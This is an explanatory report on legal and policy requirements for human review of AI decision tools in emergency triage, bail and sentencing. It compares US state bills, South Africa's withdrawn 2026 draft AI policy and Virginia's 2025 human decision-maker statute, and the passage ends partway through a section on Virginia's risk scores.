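# Human intervention requirements for AI in healthcare and criminal justice

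## What a human intervention requirement asks for

A human intervention requirement is a rule that a person must be able to review, change, stop or replace what an artificial intelligence (AI) system decides or recommends, before or after it takes effect. Such rules appear in statutes, agency guidance, court rulings and hospital policies, under names like human oversight, human review and "human in the loop". They apply to the provider, which builds or sells the system, or to the deployer, such as a hospital, insurer, court or police force that uses it. Much of the software is decision support, meaning that it informs a person's decision without formally making it. A person is already involved in those cases, and the hard part is finding out whether their involvement makes any difference.

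Medicine and criminal justice attract these rules because a wrong output in a hospital can injure or kill someone, and one in a courtroom or police station can deprive someone of their liberty. Green (2021) writes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that policymakers call for human oversight most strongly in high-stakes public decisions, partly because people expect an official to consider the individual in front of them. Both sectors also have licensed or sworn decision-makers, so a legislature that wants a responsible human in the process can use an existing role. A nurse can lose a licence, and a higher court can reverse a judge. Green describes how the supreme courts of Indiana (2010) and Wisconsin (2016) accepted risk scores in criminal sentencing on the ground that judges keep discretion over how to use them.

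### Forms of intervention

Two existing tools show how the forms differ. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes software that three US emergency departments use to sort arriving patients. The software uses a patient's age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and active medical problems to estimate the probabilities of critical care, emergency surgery and hospital admission. It then converts these into a recommended urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Patients with a high enough probability of critical care or emergency surgery get a 1 or a 2, and the software sorts everyone else by probability of admission. Within seconds, the triage nurse sees the recommended level with a plain-language explanation, and may assign a different one. The nurse's choice matters because high-urgency patients get immediate evaluation and low-urgency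 patients often go to a fast track.

The bail example is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score that US courts use before trial. It rates a defendant's likelihood of missing court and of being arrested again, each on a six-point scale. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an initiative that supports courts using the PSA, tells each jurisdiction to build a grid that matches the pair of scores to a presumptive release level. The lowest level adds no conditions, while higher levels can include regular reporting, a curfew or electronic monitoring. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* says that the score does not direct a judge to release or detain anyone, and that the judge should also weigh the charges, what the lawyers and any victims report, and the defendant's circumstances. APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA* says that the grid applies only after a judge has decided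 that release is appropriate.

With both tools, as described, a person must approve each decision. A patient gets an urgency level only when a nurse assigns one, and a defendant gets release conditions only when a judge orders them. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) call this human role a gate, meaning that the process produces no decision without the person's contribution.

Monitoring with power to stop, which Baum and Laux compare to a switch, lets the system act by default while a person can halt or correct it. They point to two neighbouring steps on a well-known scale of automation. On the lower step the computer acts if the human approves, and on the next it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. This reverses the effect of inattention, because a system that needs approval does not act when nobody is watching, while one that is only subject to veto keeps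 running. Neither the emergency department software nor the bail court grid operates this way. If they did, the software would assign levels by itself while a senior nurse watched the queue, ready to move a patient up or turn the tool off, and the grid would issue conditions automatically unless a duty judge objected within, say, an hour. Monitoring can also be slower. APPR wants local policy teams to meet regularly, study outcomes and adjust the grid, which may help later defendants but not the one already wearing an ankle monitor.

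An override is a person's decision to depart from the system's output, as when a nurse assigns level 2 after the software recommended level 4. In APPR's bail example, a person with no criminal history is charged with first-degree violence but scores very low, so the recommended release level would carry few or no conditions. Many jurisdictions therefore advise judges to consider a higher level in such cases. But APPR also wants jurisdictions to limit the types of exception so that exceptions do not become the norm. A judge may therefore have full legal power to override the recommendation but work under a local policy that discourages doing so often.

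In review on appeal, the affected person asks a human to reconsider a decision that has already taken effect. A defence lawyer can ask a court to reconsider release conditions, but the defendant lives under them in the meantime. In triage, this form is nearly useless unless it includes asking the nurse to reassess the patient. Green objects to after-the-fact review more generally because it leaves people already harmed by a decision to seek a remedy themselves, and many lack the knowledge or means to do so.

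Writers often sort these arrangements into three types. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and handles exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends combining them according to the stakes. It warns that approving each decision is the strongest form of control but turns into rubber-stamping as the number of cases grows.

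### Nominal review and automation bias

Rubber-stamping, or nominal review, happens when a person signs off without a real chance of reaching a different result. A legal commentary on the professional analysis site Mondaq gives the example of a reviewer who can technically reject an output but whose employer expects several hundred decisions by the end of the day. A statute can make the problem worse if it exempts decisions in which a human took part, because organisations then have a reason to claim that a human took part and little reason to explain what that human did. *Humanwashing* (2026) names this practice in its title.

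Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Green separates two kinds of error it causes. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, as when the nurse does not recheck a waiting patient because nothing flashed on the screen. In a commission error, a person follows bad advice against contrary evidence, as when the nurse follows the software's recommendation to assign level 4 to a patient who is visibly getting worse.

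Nominal review and automation bias need different inspections. An inspector can find nominal review by checking caseloads, permissions and what happens to staff who disagree. Automation bias can persist in a well-run department with plenty of time, and it probably shows up only across many cases. A low override rate is consistent with either problem, but also with a tool that is usually right, so the rate alone proves very little.

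Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective only with causal power over the outcome, epistemic access (roughly, an adequate understanding of the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A legislature can order a hospital to give its nurses power and information, but it can influence their self-control and intentions only indirectly, through workloads, training and protection for people who speak up.

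### The eight questions

An intervention protocol is the written rule that fixes who intervenes, in which cases, when, with what information and power, and what record remains. The commentary on Mondaq separates a stated control, such as a policy sentence requiring human review, from the mechanism that makes it operate and from the evidence that it operated. It then tests a control by its trigger, actor, information, authority, timing, evidence, response and feedback. A legal rule needs a slightly different list, because it must also have a scope and a sanction. An inspector who picks up a protocol should be able to find answers to these questions:

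1. Which systems and decisions does the rule cover? The PSA is an actuarial score, and a statute about "artificial intelligence" may or may not reach it, depending on the definition. A usable answer lets an inspector go through a hospital's or court's software and mark each item in or out. It also settles whether an updated version of a tool needs a fresh assessment.

2. At what moment does the person intervene? Approval beforehand can prevent a harm. Monitoring may catch one in progress, and later review can at best repair it or spare the next person. If the triage protocol promises only "review", a weekly audit of last week's patients would satisfy it.

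3. Who intervenes? "A human" could be a consultant physician or a temporary clerk. The protocol should name a role and the training or licence that goes with it. It should also state whether the person who operates the system is the same person who checks it, since Baum and Laux argue that combining the two roles invites conflicts of interest and automation bias.

4. What does the person see? A nurse who sees a bare "4" is in a worse position than one who sees the reasons for it, and both are better off than someone in a back office who never sees the patient. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, note that monitoring suffers when relevant signals are hidden, delayed or scattered across several systems. The checkable version of this answer is a list of what must be on the screen or in the file.

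5. What power does the person hold? The options run from noting a concern, through changing one result, to shutting the system down. This is hard to verify from outside. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) observes that a duty to ensure that somebody can override a system concerns a capability, and that a regulator is no better placed than a client to check it. Some traces are visible, though. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, suggests in the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that job descriptions should state the power to override explicitly, and that operators should be able to halt the whole system without risk of reprisal.

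6. How much time does the person have? *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* gives triage nurses three to five minutes to take in a patient's complaints, vital signs and history. Reading and questioning a software recommendation has to fit into the same minutes. "Adequate time" tells an inspector nothing. A minimum per case or a maximum number of cases per shift would, and the EDPS checklist includes a workload quota.

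7. What does the protocol require staff to record? A log of approvals shows that somebody clicked. A better record contains the system's output, the information available to the reviewer, the final decision and the reason for it. The EDPS wants organisations to record and analyse every override and to audit a sample of decision logs, with 10% as its example. There is a trap here: if staff must write a justification only when they disagree with the system, agreement becomes the quicker option.

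8. What follows a breach? The consequence could be a fine, a disciplinary case, a void decision or nothing at all. It also matters who bears it. Punishing the nurse for a careless sign-off makes little sense if the hospital set a caseload that left no time for anything else. In the bail court, the protocol would need to settle whether an order stands if the judge never looked past the grid.

A rule can leave some of these to local choice and still work. But if it leaves open the reviewer's power, the time and the record, an inspector has almost nothing to check practice against.

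### Risk tiers and technical standards

Legislatures seldom put all eight answers into a statute. Risk tiers are one of two devices that can supply some of them. A regulator or organisation sorts systems into tiers by the harm they could do and attaches duties to each tier. The EDPS reasons this way when it asks for more formal and fail-safe oversight of high-risk processing and accepts lighter arrangements elsewhere. A triage tool might be in a tier that requires a nurse's approval for each patient, and an appointment reminder in one that requires an occasional audit.

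A technical standard is a published specification, usually from a standards body, that turns a legal duty into testable requirements. If the law requires that a reviewer be able to stop the system, the standard would specify where the stop control appears, how quickly the software must halt, and how a tester confirms both. Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets a broad duty that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, and leaves such details to be filled in.

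| Question | What a risk tier can settle | What a technical standard can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and decisions | This is its main use | Very little; the law sets the scope |
| Moment | Approval first for some tiers, later review for others | The point at which the software must wait |
| Who | A more senior or licensed person for higher tiers | Training and tests of competence |
| What the person sees | Only whether a duty to inform applies | The contents and layout of the display |
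| Power | Which tiers require a power to override or stop | Working controls, though not a nurse's standing to contradict a manager |
| Time | Usually nothing | How to measure the time a proper review takes |
| Record | Whether the deployer must keep one | Its contents, format and retention |
| Breach | Heavier penalties for higher tiers | Nothing; it can only help to prove the breach |

The EDPS checklist is meant for self-assessment and is not a standard. An inspector could test many of its items, but the EDPS expressly says that it is not a formal compliance tool. The checklist calls for a maximum workload per shift but lets the organisation set the number.

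### The wording of US state bills

Green surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, following the model of Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Another 14 stressed human discretion. The remaining seven required "meaningful" human involvement, but none defined the word precisely.

American state legislatures have since introduced many more terms. In *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, Khan (2026) reviewed US bills as of August 2026 and found requirements for "oversight", "significant oversight", "review", "meaningful review", "affirmative review", "involvement" and "intervention". Some bills prohibit "solely relying" on AI, and others require a human to be the "final" decision-maker. It is far from clear that a court would treat any two of these phrases as equivalent.

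The simplest bills in Khan's survey require only some human review. One of them is Virginia's 2025 law on criminal justice decisions, which requires "human involvement". Under Kentucky's public-sector law of the same year, whether review is needed at all depends on the risk or the use. Weaker versions only require a company to report whether a human reviewer takes part. Others lift the duty to disclose the use of AI once a person has reviewed the document, so even a cursory review can avoid disclosure.

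A more demanding group of requirements focuses on the worker's power to override the AI. The federal Right to Override Act, a 2025 bill, would let healthcare workers override decision support whenever they judge, as professionals, that doing so is better for the patient. A California bill on critical infrastructure (SB 1011) would give workers "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. An earlier version would also have barred companies from using performance metrics that might pressure workers into accepting the output. That provision, since removed, was meant to stop workers from reviewing outputs in name only, which a right to override does not prevent by itself.

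Other bills set rules for the evidence behind a decision. California's SB 947 would require a human reviewer to compile independent evidence about a worker before an employer acts on an algorithmic recommendation, and Washington's SB 5956 takes a similar approach to school discipline. A last group of bills reserves whole tasks for people. Illinois's SB 3702 lists nursing assessments, care plans, and triage, admission, discharge and transfer determinations as work that AI cannot perform. This bill is much clearer about which decisions it covers, but with a tool like the one Levin and colleagues describe, it would still be unclear whether recommending a triage level counts as performing triage.

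Official advice to state governments is looser still. *Regulating AI* (2026) quotes a Georgia recommendation to "encourage" human-in-the-loop frameworks in sensitive sectors and a New Jersey direction that humans "remain actively involved". Oregon's committee treated the scope as an open question and asked for a framework to determine which uses need a human in the loop at all.

None of the bill wording that Khan quotes specifies how long a review must take. Under California's AB 2575, nurses and doctors would not be legally liable for harm that an AI system caused. The worry behind such a clause is that workers will take the blame for a system's failure, a position the researcher Madeleine Elish calls the "moral crumple zone".

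## South Africa's 2026 draft AI policy and its general call for human oversight

South Africa has no statute devoted to AI. On 10 April 2026, its government published the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), which called for human oversight of AI across the economy. The responsible minister withdrew it sixteen days later because its reference list cited works that did not exist. The draft repeatedly called for human control but gave hospitals and courts very little practical guidance on how to comply.

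### From framework to withdrawal

The draft followed a national AI policy framework, which the government adopted on 7 August 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department of Communications and Digital Technologies withdrew draft national Artificial Intelligence policy*. Consultation opened that October. The consultation covered skills, digital infrastructure, research and the use of AI in the public sector, and drew 32 submissions. When officials briefed Parliament in February 2026, they described the coming policy as "middle of the road", meaning less strict than the EU's rules, which the department thought could stifle innovation. TechCentral's *Cabinet approves draft AI policy for public comment* (2026) adds that the final policy was to be the basis for later regulations and perhaps an AI Act.

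The public had until 10 June to comment on the draft policy. Before then, News24 discovered that several academic journals in its reference list were fictitious, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). TechCentral's *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* reports that at least six of the 67 entries were fictitious. Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, announced the policy's withdrawal on 26 April, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). In his statement, quoted in Fasken's *The hallucinatory irony of it all* (2026), he said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them, and that the lapse proved the need for "vigilant human oversight". Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*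 (2026), and a gazette notice of 12 June made it formal.

No revised draft had appeared by mid-November 2026. In May the department told Parliament that a panel of seven experts would review the text, that Cabinet would get it by November, and that it would be published in January 2027, according to Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal*. The target for Cabinet then slipped to March 2027, according to Van Rooyen (2026) in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*. The public will not see the text until Cabinet approves it for comment, as Whitehead (2026) reported in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*. Officials were due to update Parliament's communications committee on 17 November but told MPs they had no mandate to do so, according to iAfrica's *SA Officials Fail to Brief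 Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*.

### What the draft requires

Most of the relevant provisions are under the heading "Human Control of Technology". The central one is an instruction to ensure that "critical AI decisions involve human oversight (especially in Generative AI)". The department did not define a critical decision. Generative AI produces text, images and similar material, so the emphasis is more on chatbots than on bail scores or software that reads X-rays. The same provision calls for "specific thresholds for human intervention, even for high-risk areas", but sets none. The word "even" is odd, since most readers would expect high-risk areas to need thresholds first. A later line calls for regular study of which thresholds are acceptable and for publication of the results, but does not say who should do this.

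The department also counted reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF) as part of this oversight. In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs during training, and the developer adjusts the model towards the outputs they prefer. This may well improve the model, but the raters finish before a hospital starts using the system, so they cannot stop a wrong result for a particular patient. The draft also treats data labelling and model validation as stages of human intervention. Under this wording, a provider could claim to have a human in the loop even if nobody at the hospital reviewed anything.

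Other provisions deal more directly with decisions. Under the draft, AI "should not replace human decision-making, particularly in critical government functions". Critical systems should have "built-in safety brakes" and always remain under human control. Consumers should have the option of dealing with a person "where feasible". DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) infers that organisations would probably have had to let people intervene in or override automated outcomes. That is a fair guess at what the department wanted, but the part on human control never mentions overriding an output.

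The draft refers to healthcare throughout. The department listed it with education and agriculture as a critical sector for AI and planned pilot projects in predictive diagnostics. It included healthcare and law enforcement among its examples of high-risk contexts in which organisations must be able to explain a system's outputs, and planned guidelines for both fields. The draft contains little on criminal justice beyond policing. It includes "justice" in a list of public services that AI might improve, but does not cover bail, sentencing or a judge's use of a risk score.

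The draft policy forbids uses of AI that violate section 35 of the Constitution, which protects arrested, detained and accused people. The prohibition omits the rights to life (section 11) and to a hearing in court (section 34), which appear only in a separate list of rights that AI "may be used to advance". This may be a drafting error, but the omitted rights matter in hospitals and courts.

The department also planned risk tiers, with strict rules for high-risk systems, much as in the EU AI Act. Its timetable refers to unacceptable, high, medium and low risks without explaining how systems are classified. The draft gives credit scoring, law enforcement and healthcare as examples of high risk in one place, and water systems, energy grids and emergency responses in another. Draft requirements for unacceptable risks were to come in 2025/26, rules for high-risk uses in 2026/27, and the rest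 in 2027/28. If those are government financial years, which end in March, the first ended before the draft came out. Some provisions, including a licence for deploying high-risk systems, are labelled "OPTION". The draft contains no penalties.

### Answers to the eight questions

| Question | What the draft provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and decisions | "Critical" decisions and "high-risk" systems, with examples | The definition of both terms |
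| Moment | All development stages, and "predetermined points" of intervention | Which points, and whether they come before a decision takes effect |
| Who | A plan to specify competence levels for people who oversee high-stakes AI | The levels, and the role that reviews each decision |
| What the person sees | "Sufficiently explainable" outputs | How much is sufficient, and what must be on the reviewer's screen |
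| Power | Safety brakes and human control of critical systems | Whether a reviewer can change a single result |
| Time | Nothing | Everything |
| Record | Auditable high-risk systems and published audits | What a log of human review must contain |
| Breach | An ombudsperson for people who want to challenge a decision, and a compensation fund | Penalties, and whether the decision stands |

After the withdrawal, DLA Piper listed similar gaps, including when humans must intervene, what an audit requires, how parties in a supply chain share responsibility, and what penalties apply.

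For automated decisions, the department also pointed to section 71 of the Protection of Personal Information Act, South Africa's 2013 data protection statute, which, unlike the draft, is already in force. According to iAfrica's *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules*, the section restricts certain decisions about people that rest solely on automated profiling and have legal or similarly substantial effects, subject to exceptions and safeguards. But it is another of the "solely" rules that Green counted in his survey, so it probably does not cover a decision in which a nurse or magistrate takes part. The department described section 71 as a tool for explainability and transparency, and did not link it to human review.

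### An inspector at a hospital and a court

It is unclear which body would have checked compliance with the draft's call for human oversight if the draft had become binding unchanged. The department proposed an AI Regulatory Authority in one chapter and an AI Regulatory Council in another. It also proposed a forum of seven existing bodies, including the communications regulator, the central bank and the competition authority, but none of the seven deals mainly with hospitals or courts.

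Suppose an inspector visits a hospital where software marks chest X-rays as suspicious or normal and a radiologist signs the reports. If the manager asks what the hospital should have been doing, the inspector can point out that healthcare is a critical sector, but cannot say whether marking an X-ray as normal is a "critical AI decision", or whether the radiologist should look at the image before or after seeing the software's result. Any penalty would be hard to defend, because it is unfair to punish an organisation for missing a requirement it had no way of knowing, and a court may refuse to do it. Lawyers who advised on the draft had the same trouble. Deneys, a South African law firm, read it as a mandate for human oversight and told financial firms that it underscored "the need for robust human review processes", but a client would still have had to guess how many reviewers to hire.

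The inspector then asks for evidence, and the hospital produces a log with a radiologist's name and a time next to each report. The draft requires high-risk systems to be auditable but does not specify what the record of the human's part should contain, so the inspector has no grounds under the draft to fail this log. The log omits the software's results, so nobody can count how often the radiologist disagreed with them. The times may show that one person signed 300 reports in a shift, but the draft sets no maximum to compare that with. If the draft required the radiologist to record a reading before seeing the software's result, and the log to show both with their times, the inspector could pull 50 files and count the failures in an afternoon.

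Finding someone to hold responsible is no easier. The draft calls for "a named accountable official or entity", but the hospital can name itself or its head of IT rather than someone who reads X-rays. If a patient's tumour goes unnoticed, the hospital can blame the radiologist, the radiologist can blame the caseload, and the software provider can blame the way the hospital set up the software. Foreign providers would have to meet local accountability standards, but nobody has written them. The proposed compensation fund might pay the patient where liability is hard to determine, but it would give nobody a reason to change the radiologists' shifts.

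The hospital can therefore pass on the radiologist's signature alone, because a person took part in every decision and the draft contains no test that would expose nominal review. The policy's own history shows how little a signature proves. The minister and the acting director-general both dated their approvals 9 April, after Cabinet had approved the text. Malatsi later told MPs that internal checks had not flagged the fictitious references before News24 exposed them, Reuters reported. People at all three levels could have approved the 86-page policy without opening a single source.

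Suppose the inspector next visits a magistrates' court that uses a bail score like the PSA. The clerk can argue that the draft's high-risk examples include law enforcement but that a court is not the police. Even if the inspector wins that argument, the magistrate has signed every order, so on paper AI has not replaced human decision-making. The file contains the order and perhaps the score, but the draft does not require the magistrate to give reasons for following or departing from the score.

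South Africa's Constitution also forbids organs of state to interfere with the functioning of the courts, an obstacle that did not arise with the hospital. An official from an AI regulator could therefore hardly question a magistrate about how long she had thought about a score. The accused could challenge an AI-driven decision before the proposed ombudsperson, but the magistrate could reply that the decision was hers. A workable rule for courts would probably have to place duties on the administration, such as requiring staff to keep the score and its inputs in the file, and leave a higher court to review the quality of the magistrate's reasoning.

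### The case for open wording

Defenders of the draft can answer much of this criticism well by saying that the government never meant an inspector to enforce it. Bowmans' *South Africa* (2026) told businesses on the day of publication that the draft was not binding law. In its explanatory note, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies called the text a starting point and said the wording was deliberately open-ended because officials wanted industry and subject experts to help find the right definitions. Criticizing the draft for lacking penalties is a little unfair, since the government announces in it that regulations will follow.

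The two sectors also differ in ways that favour letting each write its own detailed rules. A radiologist may read hundreds of images alone, while a magistrate hears from both sides in public. A time limit or record-keeping rule that suits one could be useless for the other, and a communications department has no expertise in either field. Jeanette Morwane, the official responsible for the redraft, defended this approach in July 2026, telling TechCentral that the department did not want to prescribe to sectors "because they understand the architecture of their sectors".

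Detailed rules written early can also lock in bad practice. If a regulation guaranteed radiologists at least one minute per image, hospitals would plan shifts around one minute, even for difficult images that need ten. If researchers later found that patients do better when radiologists read a small share of the images slowly and leave the rest to the software, a hospital that adopted this method would be breaking the law. A general duty can also cover evasion that a checklist misses, since a hospital can tick every item and still run a sham review. Courts can also give loose wording a firmer meaning over time, as European courts have done with the rule on solely automated decisions.

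The strength of this defence depends on whether the later rules arrive, and the draft gave little reason to expect them for medicine and criminal justice. The department promised working groups to write sector plans, but it named only manufacturing, energy, infrastructure, transport and trade, with others to be added where a need was identified. The draft also planned guidelines for healthcare and law enforcement, but it did not say who would write them or set a separate date for them. Even without caseload figures, a policy can specify who must write the rule for hospitals, by when, and what hospitals should do until then. It could also require, from the start, a basic record of the system's output, the person's decision and the time between them. This would fix few details in advance and would give whoever later wrote the detailed rule some evidence to work from.

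Khusela Diko, who chairs parliament's communications committee, told TechCentral that the new policy "needs to go beyond principles". iAfrica reported that in November the committee's researcher, Khanyisani Xulu, proposed an AI Act with risk-based rules, independent audits of high-impact systems, and humans "in command" of significant decisions. MPs welcomed the research but questioned whether anyone can realistically audit complex AI systems, and they worried about overlapping regulators and the effect on innovation. "In command" sounds stronger than "in the loop", but without further detail the radiologist with 300 reports would meet that requirement just as easily. Meanwhile, King V, a South African corporate governance code, recommends that organisations have human oversight and override mechanisms in proportion to risk, which iAfrica describes as relevant whatever happens to the national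 policy.

### A mandate that covers too much

Requiring a person to check everything would overcorrect for these problems. One objection to a 2026 proposal in Russia was that doctors would have to recheck every scan the software had cleared as normal. Such software saves time mainly by letting doctors spend less of it on healthy patients. If a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays a day and the software clears 800, rechecking those 800 at two minutes each takes nearly 27 hours of radiologists' time a day, on top of the time needed for the 200 suspicious ones. The hospital would have to drop the software, hire several radiologists, or let the existing ones skim, which is probably the most likely result. After a few hundred normal images in a row, a doctor expects the next one to be normal too, so a duty to check everything can itself produce nominal review.

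Parts of the South African draft are broad enough to raise the same objection. If critical systems must "always" remain under human control, and AI should not replace human decision-making, then X-ray software is arguably not allowed to clear a scan by itself. On a looser reading, the same words permit any system that a person can switch off. A hospital manager would naturally choose the looser reading, and an inspector would have no text to prove the manager wrong.

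Still, it would be dangerous to exempt cleared scans from review altogether, because a missed tumour can go unnoticed for longest when no alert prompts anyone to look again (the omission error that Green describes). A narrower rule could require radiologists to recheck a random sample of the cleared scans, together with every scan on which the software's confidence falls below a set level. With a 5% sample, the hospital in the example would recheck 40 cleared scans a day, which would take 80 minutes. Whether 5% is enough depends on how often the software misses disease. If it does so in one of every 1,000 scans it clears, the sample will include a missed case about once every 25 days, and in that time the software will have missed disease in about 20 patients. A regulator might reasonably decide that this is too slow and ask for a larger sample while the software is new.

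## Virginia's human decision-maker rule in criminal cases

Virginia's rule on human decision-makers in criminal cases is binding law, unlike South Africa's withdrawn draft. Delegate Cliff Hayes introduced it as House Bill (HB) 1642 in January 2025, and it took effect on 1 July 2025. According to WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025), Hayes argued that the rule would prevent over-reliance on AI tools, which he said often have biases and lack transparency. The statute makes it fairly clear who must decide, but does much less to ensure that this person thinks about the decision.

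### The text and its earlier versions

The rule is three sentences long in the Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025). The first assigns to "the judicial officer or other person charged with making such decision" decisions on detention or release before trial, prosecution, adjudication (broadly, the finding of guilt), sentencing, probation, parole, correctional supervision and rehabilitation. The law is known for its second sentence: "No such decision shall be made without the involvement of a human decision-maker." The third makes the use of a tool's recommendation or prediction subject to "any challenge or objection permitted by law", which appears to preserve existing objections without creating new ones.

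The sentences about who decides apply whether or not anyone used AI, so an inspector doesn't have to classify the software before checking whether a person made the decision. The definition of an AI-based tool matters only for the sentence on objections. It covers any "machine-based system or algorithm" that analyses data and generates recommendations or predictions, so it probably includes simple points-based scores as well as machine learning. A lawyer could still dispute whether it covers a score that a probation officer adds up on a worksheet, because "machine-based" may describe "algorithm" as well as "system".

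Hayes's original text, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025), was stricter. It required a "qualified" person to review and approve a tool's output before anyone used it to make or inform a decision. It also required a record of the output and the reasons for accepting, modifying or rejecting it. Because reasons were required in every case, accepting the output would not have been quicker than changing or rejecting it.

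The record requirement was dropped before the month ended. The House committee's substitute for *House Bill No. 1642* (2025) barred using a tool's output as the "sole basis" for a decision and required a human to make the final one. It also omitted sentencing from its list of decisions, perhaps by accident. The Senate committee's substitute for *House Bill No. 1642* (2025) restored sentencing and prohibited decisions made "solely on the basis" of a tool's recommendation or prediction.

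Governor Glenn Youngkin then returned the bill with a recommendation to require human oversight, and both chambers accepted it unanimously, according to The JCR's *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes* (2025). The article's publisher, a court reporters' association, had lobbied for the change. The final act, the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 637* (2025), replaces the Senate committee's "solely on the basis" wording with the "involvement" sentence.

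The new wording is arguably weaker, although the association welcomed it as a gain for human oversight. Under the Senate wording, if a judge always followed the score, a defence lawyer could have argued that the judge decided solely on the basis of the tool. Under the enacted wording, the judge's involvement seems to be enough. In practice, the lawyer would have struggled to prove "solely" without a record of the judge's reasons, so the more important loss probably came in January, when the House committee removed the duty to keep one.

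### The vetoed bill on high-risk AI

In the same session, legislators passed HB 2094, a much longer bill on companies that develop or use high-risk AI. Youngkin vetoed it on 24 March 2025, the same day he returned HB 1642, and the House sustained the veto on 2 April (Plural Policy, 2025). In *Governor's Veto* (Governor of Virginia, 2025), he called the framework burdensome, especially for small firms without large compliance departments, and argued that existing laws on discrimination, privacy and data use already protected people.

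The two bills overlapped less than their subjects suggest. The Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025) listed parole, probation and pardons among its "consequential decisions", along with access to healthcare, jobs and housing. But only a "person" could be a deployer, and the bill's definition of "person" excluded government bodies, so a state parole board using a risk score would have had no duties under it.

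It also made human review part of the test for whether a system was high-risk. A system qualified if its makers intended it to decide autonomously or to be a "substantial factor" in a decision. It could be a substantial factor only if someone used its output without human review or without "meaningful consideration by a human". A company could have argued that the law didn't cover its system once it added a reviewer, provided that the reviewer's consideration was "meaningful", which the drafters did not define.

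For the systems it covered, HB 2094 included many of the safeguards that HB 1642 lacks. The full text in AGORA's *Virginia HB2094 (High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer And Deployer Act)* (2025) required deployers to adopt a risk management policy and complete an impact assessment before using a system. If the system contributed to an adverse decision based on data from sources other than the affected person, that person would have received the main reasons and a chance to appeal, with human review where "technically reasonable and practicable". Companies that followed a recognised risk framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, would have been presumed to comply. Only the attorney general could have enforced the act. The bill exempted healthcare providers and insurers covered by federal health privacy law when they supplied AI recommendations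 that required a clinician to carry them out, which would have excluded much decision support.

### The eight questions in Virginia

| Question | HB 1642 as introduced | HB 1642 as enacted | HB 2094, vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems and decisions | AI tools used for criminal justice | Eight listed kinds of decision, with or without AI | High-risk systems that businesses use for listed decisions |
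| Moment | Before anyone uses the output | When the official decides | On appeal, after an adverse decision |
| Who | A "qualified" decision-maker, undefined | The official who already holds the power | Not specified |
| What the person sees | The tool's output | Not specified | Not specified for the reviewer |
| Power | To accept, modify or reject the output | To make the decision | Not specified |
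| Time | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Record | The output and the reasons for following or departing from it | None | Impact assessments, kept for at least three years |
| Breach | Not specified | Existing legal challenges | Up to $1,000 per violation, or $1,000 to $10,000 if wilful |

The statute has some force against full automation and against decisions made by the wrong person. Suppose an inspector finds that software at a Virginia probation office moved a man from monthly to weekly reporting overnight, without any officer seeing the change. That is a decision about correctional supervision with no human involvement, and the inspector could prove the breach from the software's logs. The inspector could also find a breach if a clerk had decided a matter that the law gives to a judge.

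Suppose a Virginia judge sentences forty people in a morning and adopts the AI recommendation at the top of each file without reading further. She is the judicial officer, and she made each decision herself. The enacted text doesn't create an inspector to review her conduct, and even if one existed, the inspector would have no ground for finding a violation, because the text sets no minimum review time, doesn't list what she must read, and doesn't require her to write anything down.

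The Supreme Court of Virginia has filled a small part of the gap with its *Rules for Generative AI Use* (2024, amended May 2025). The rules quote the statute and require people working in the judicial system to complete training and verify anything an AI tool generates. The court enforces them through its conduct code for employees, so a careless user can face discipline. But the rules deal with generative AI, which does not include risk scores that rank defendants by points.

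A later proposal, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1294* (2026), would add disclosure duties to the same section of the code. Police would have to report any use of AI in an investigation, including face matching and gunshot detection, and keep the first draft of any report written with generative AI. Residents and the attorney general could sue a police agency that broke the rules. The bill would leave the sentence on human decision-makers unchanged and would not allow suits against courts. In February 2026, a House committee postponed the bill to the next session, according to VPAP's *HB1294* (2026).

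### How a risk score reaches a Virginia judge

Virginia had used risk scores for more than two decades before it passed the law. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To free up prison beds, it set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and chose to use a risk score to do so. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes how the resulting tool worked after its statewide launch in July 2002.

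After a conviction for a drug, larceny or fraud offence, a probation officer or prosecutor fills in a set of worksheets. One produces the sentence range that the state's voluntary guidelines recommend. If the range calls for jail or prison and the defendant has no violent record, another worksheet adds up points for the type of offence, gender, age, employment, marital status, recent arrests, earlier convictions and time already served in jail or prison. The total is meant to predict whether the person will be convicted of another felony within three years. (The state removed the socioeconomic items in 2013.)

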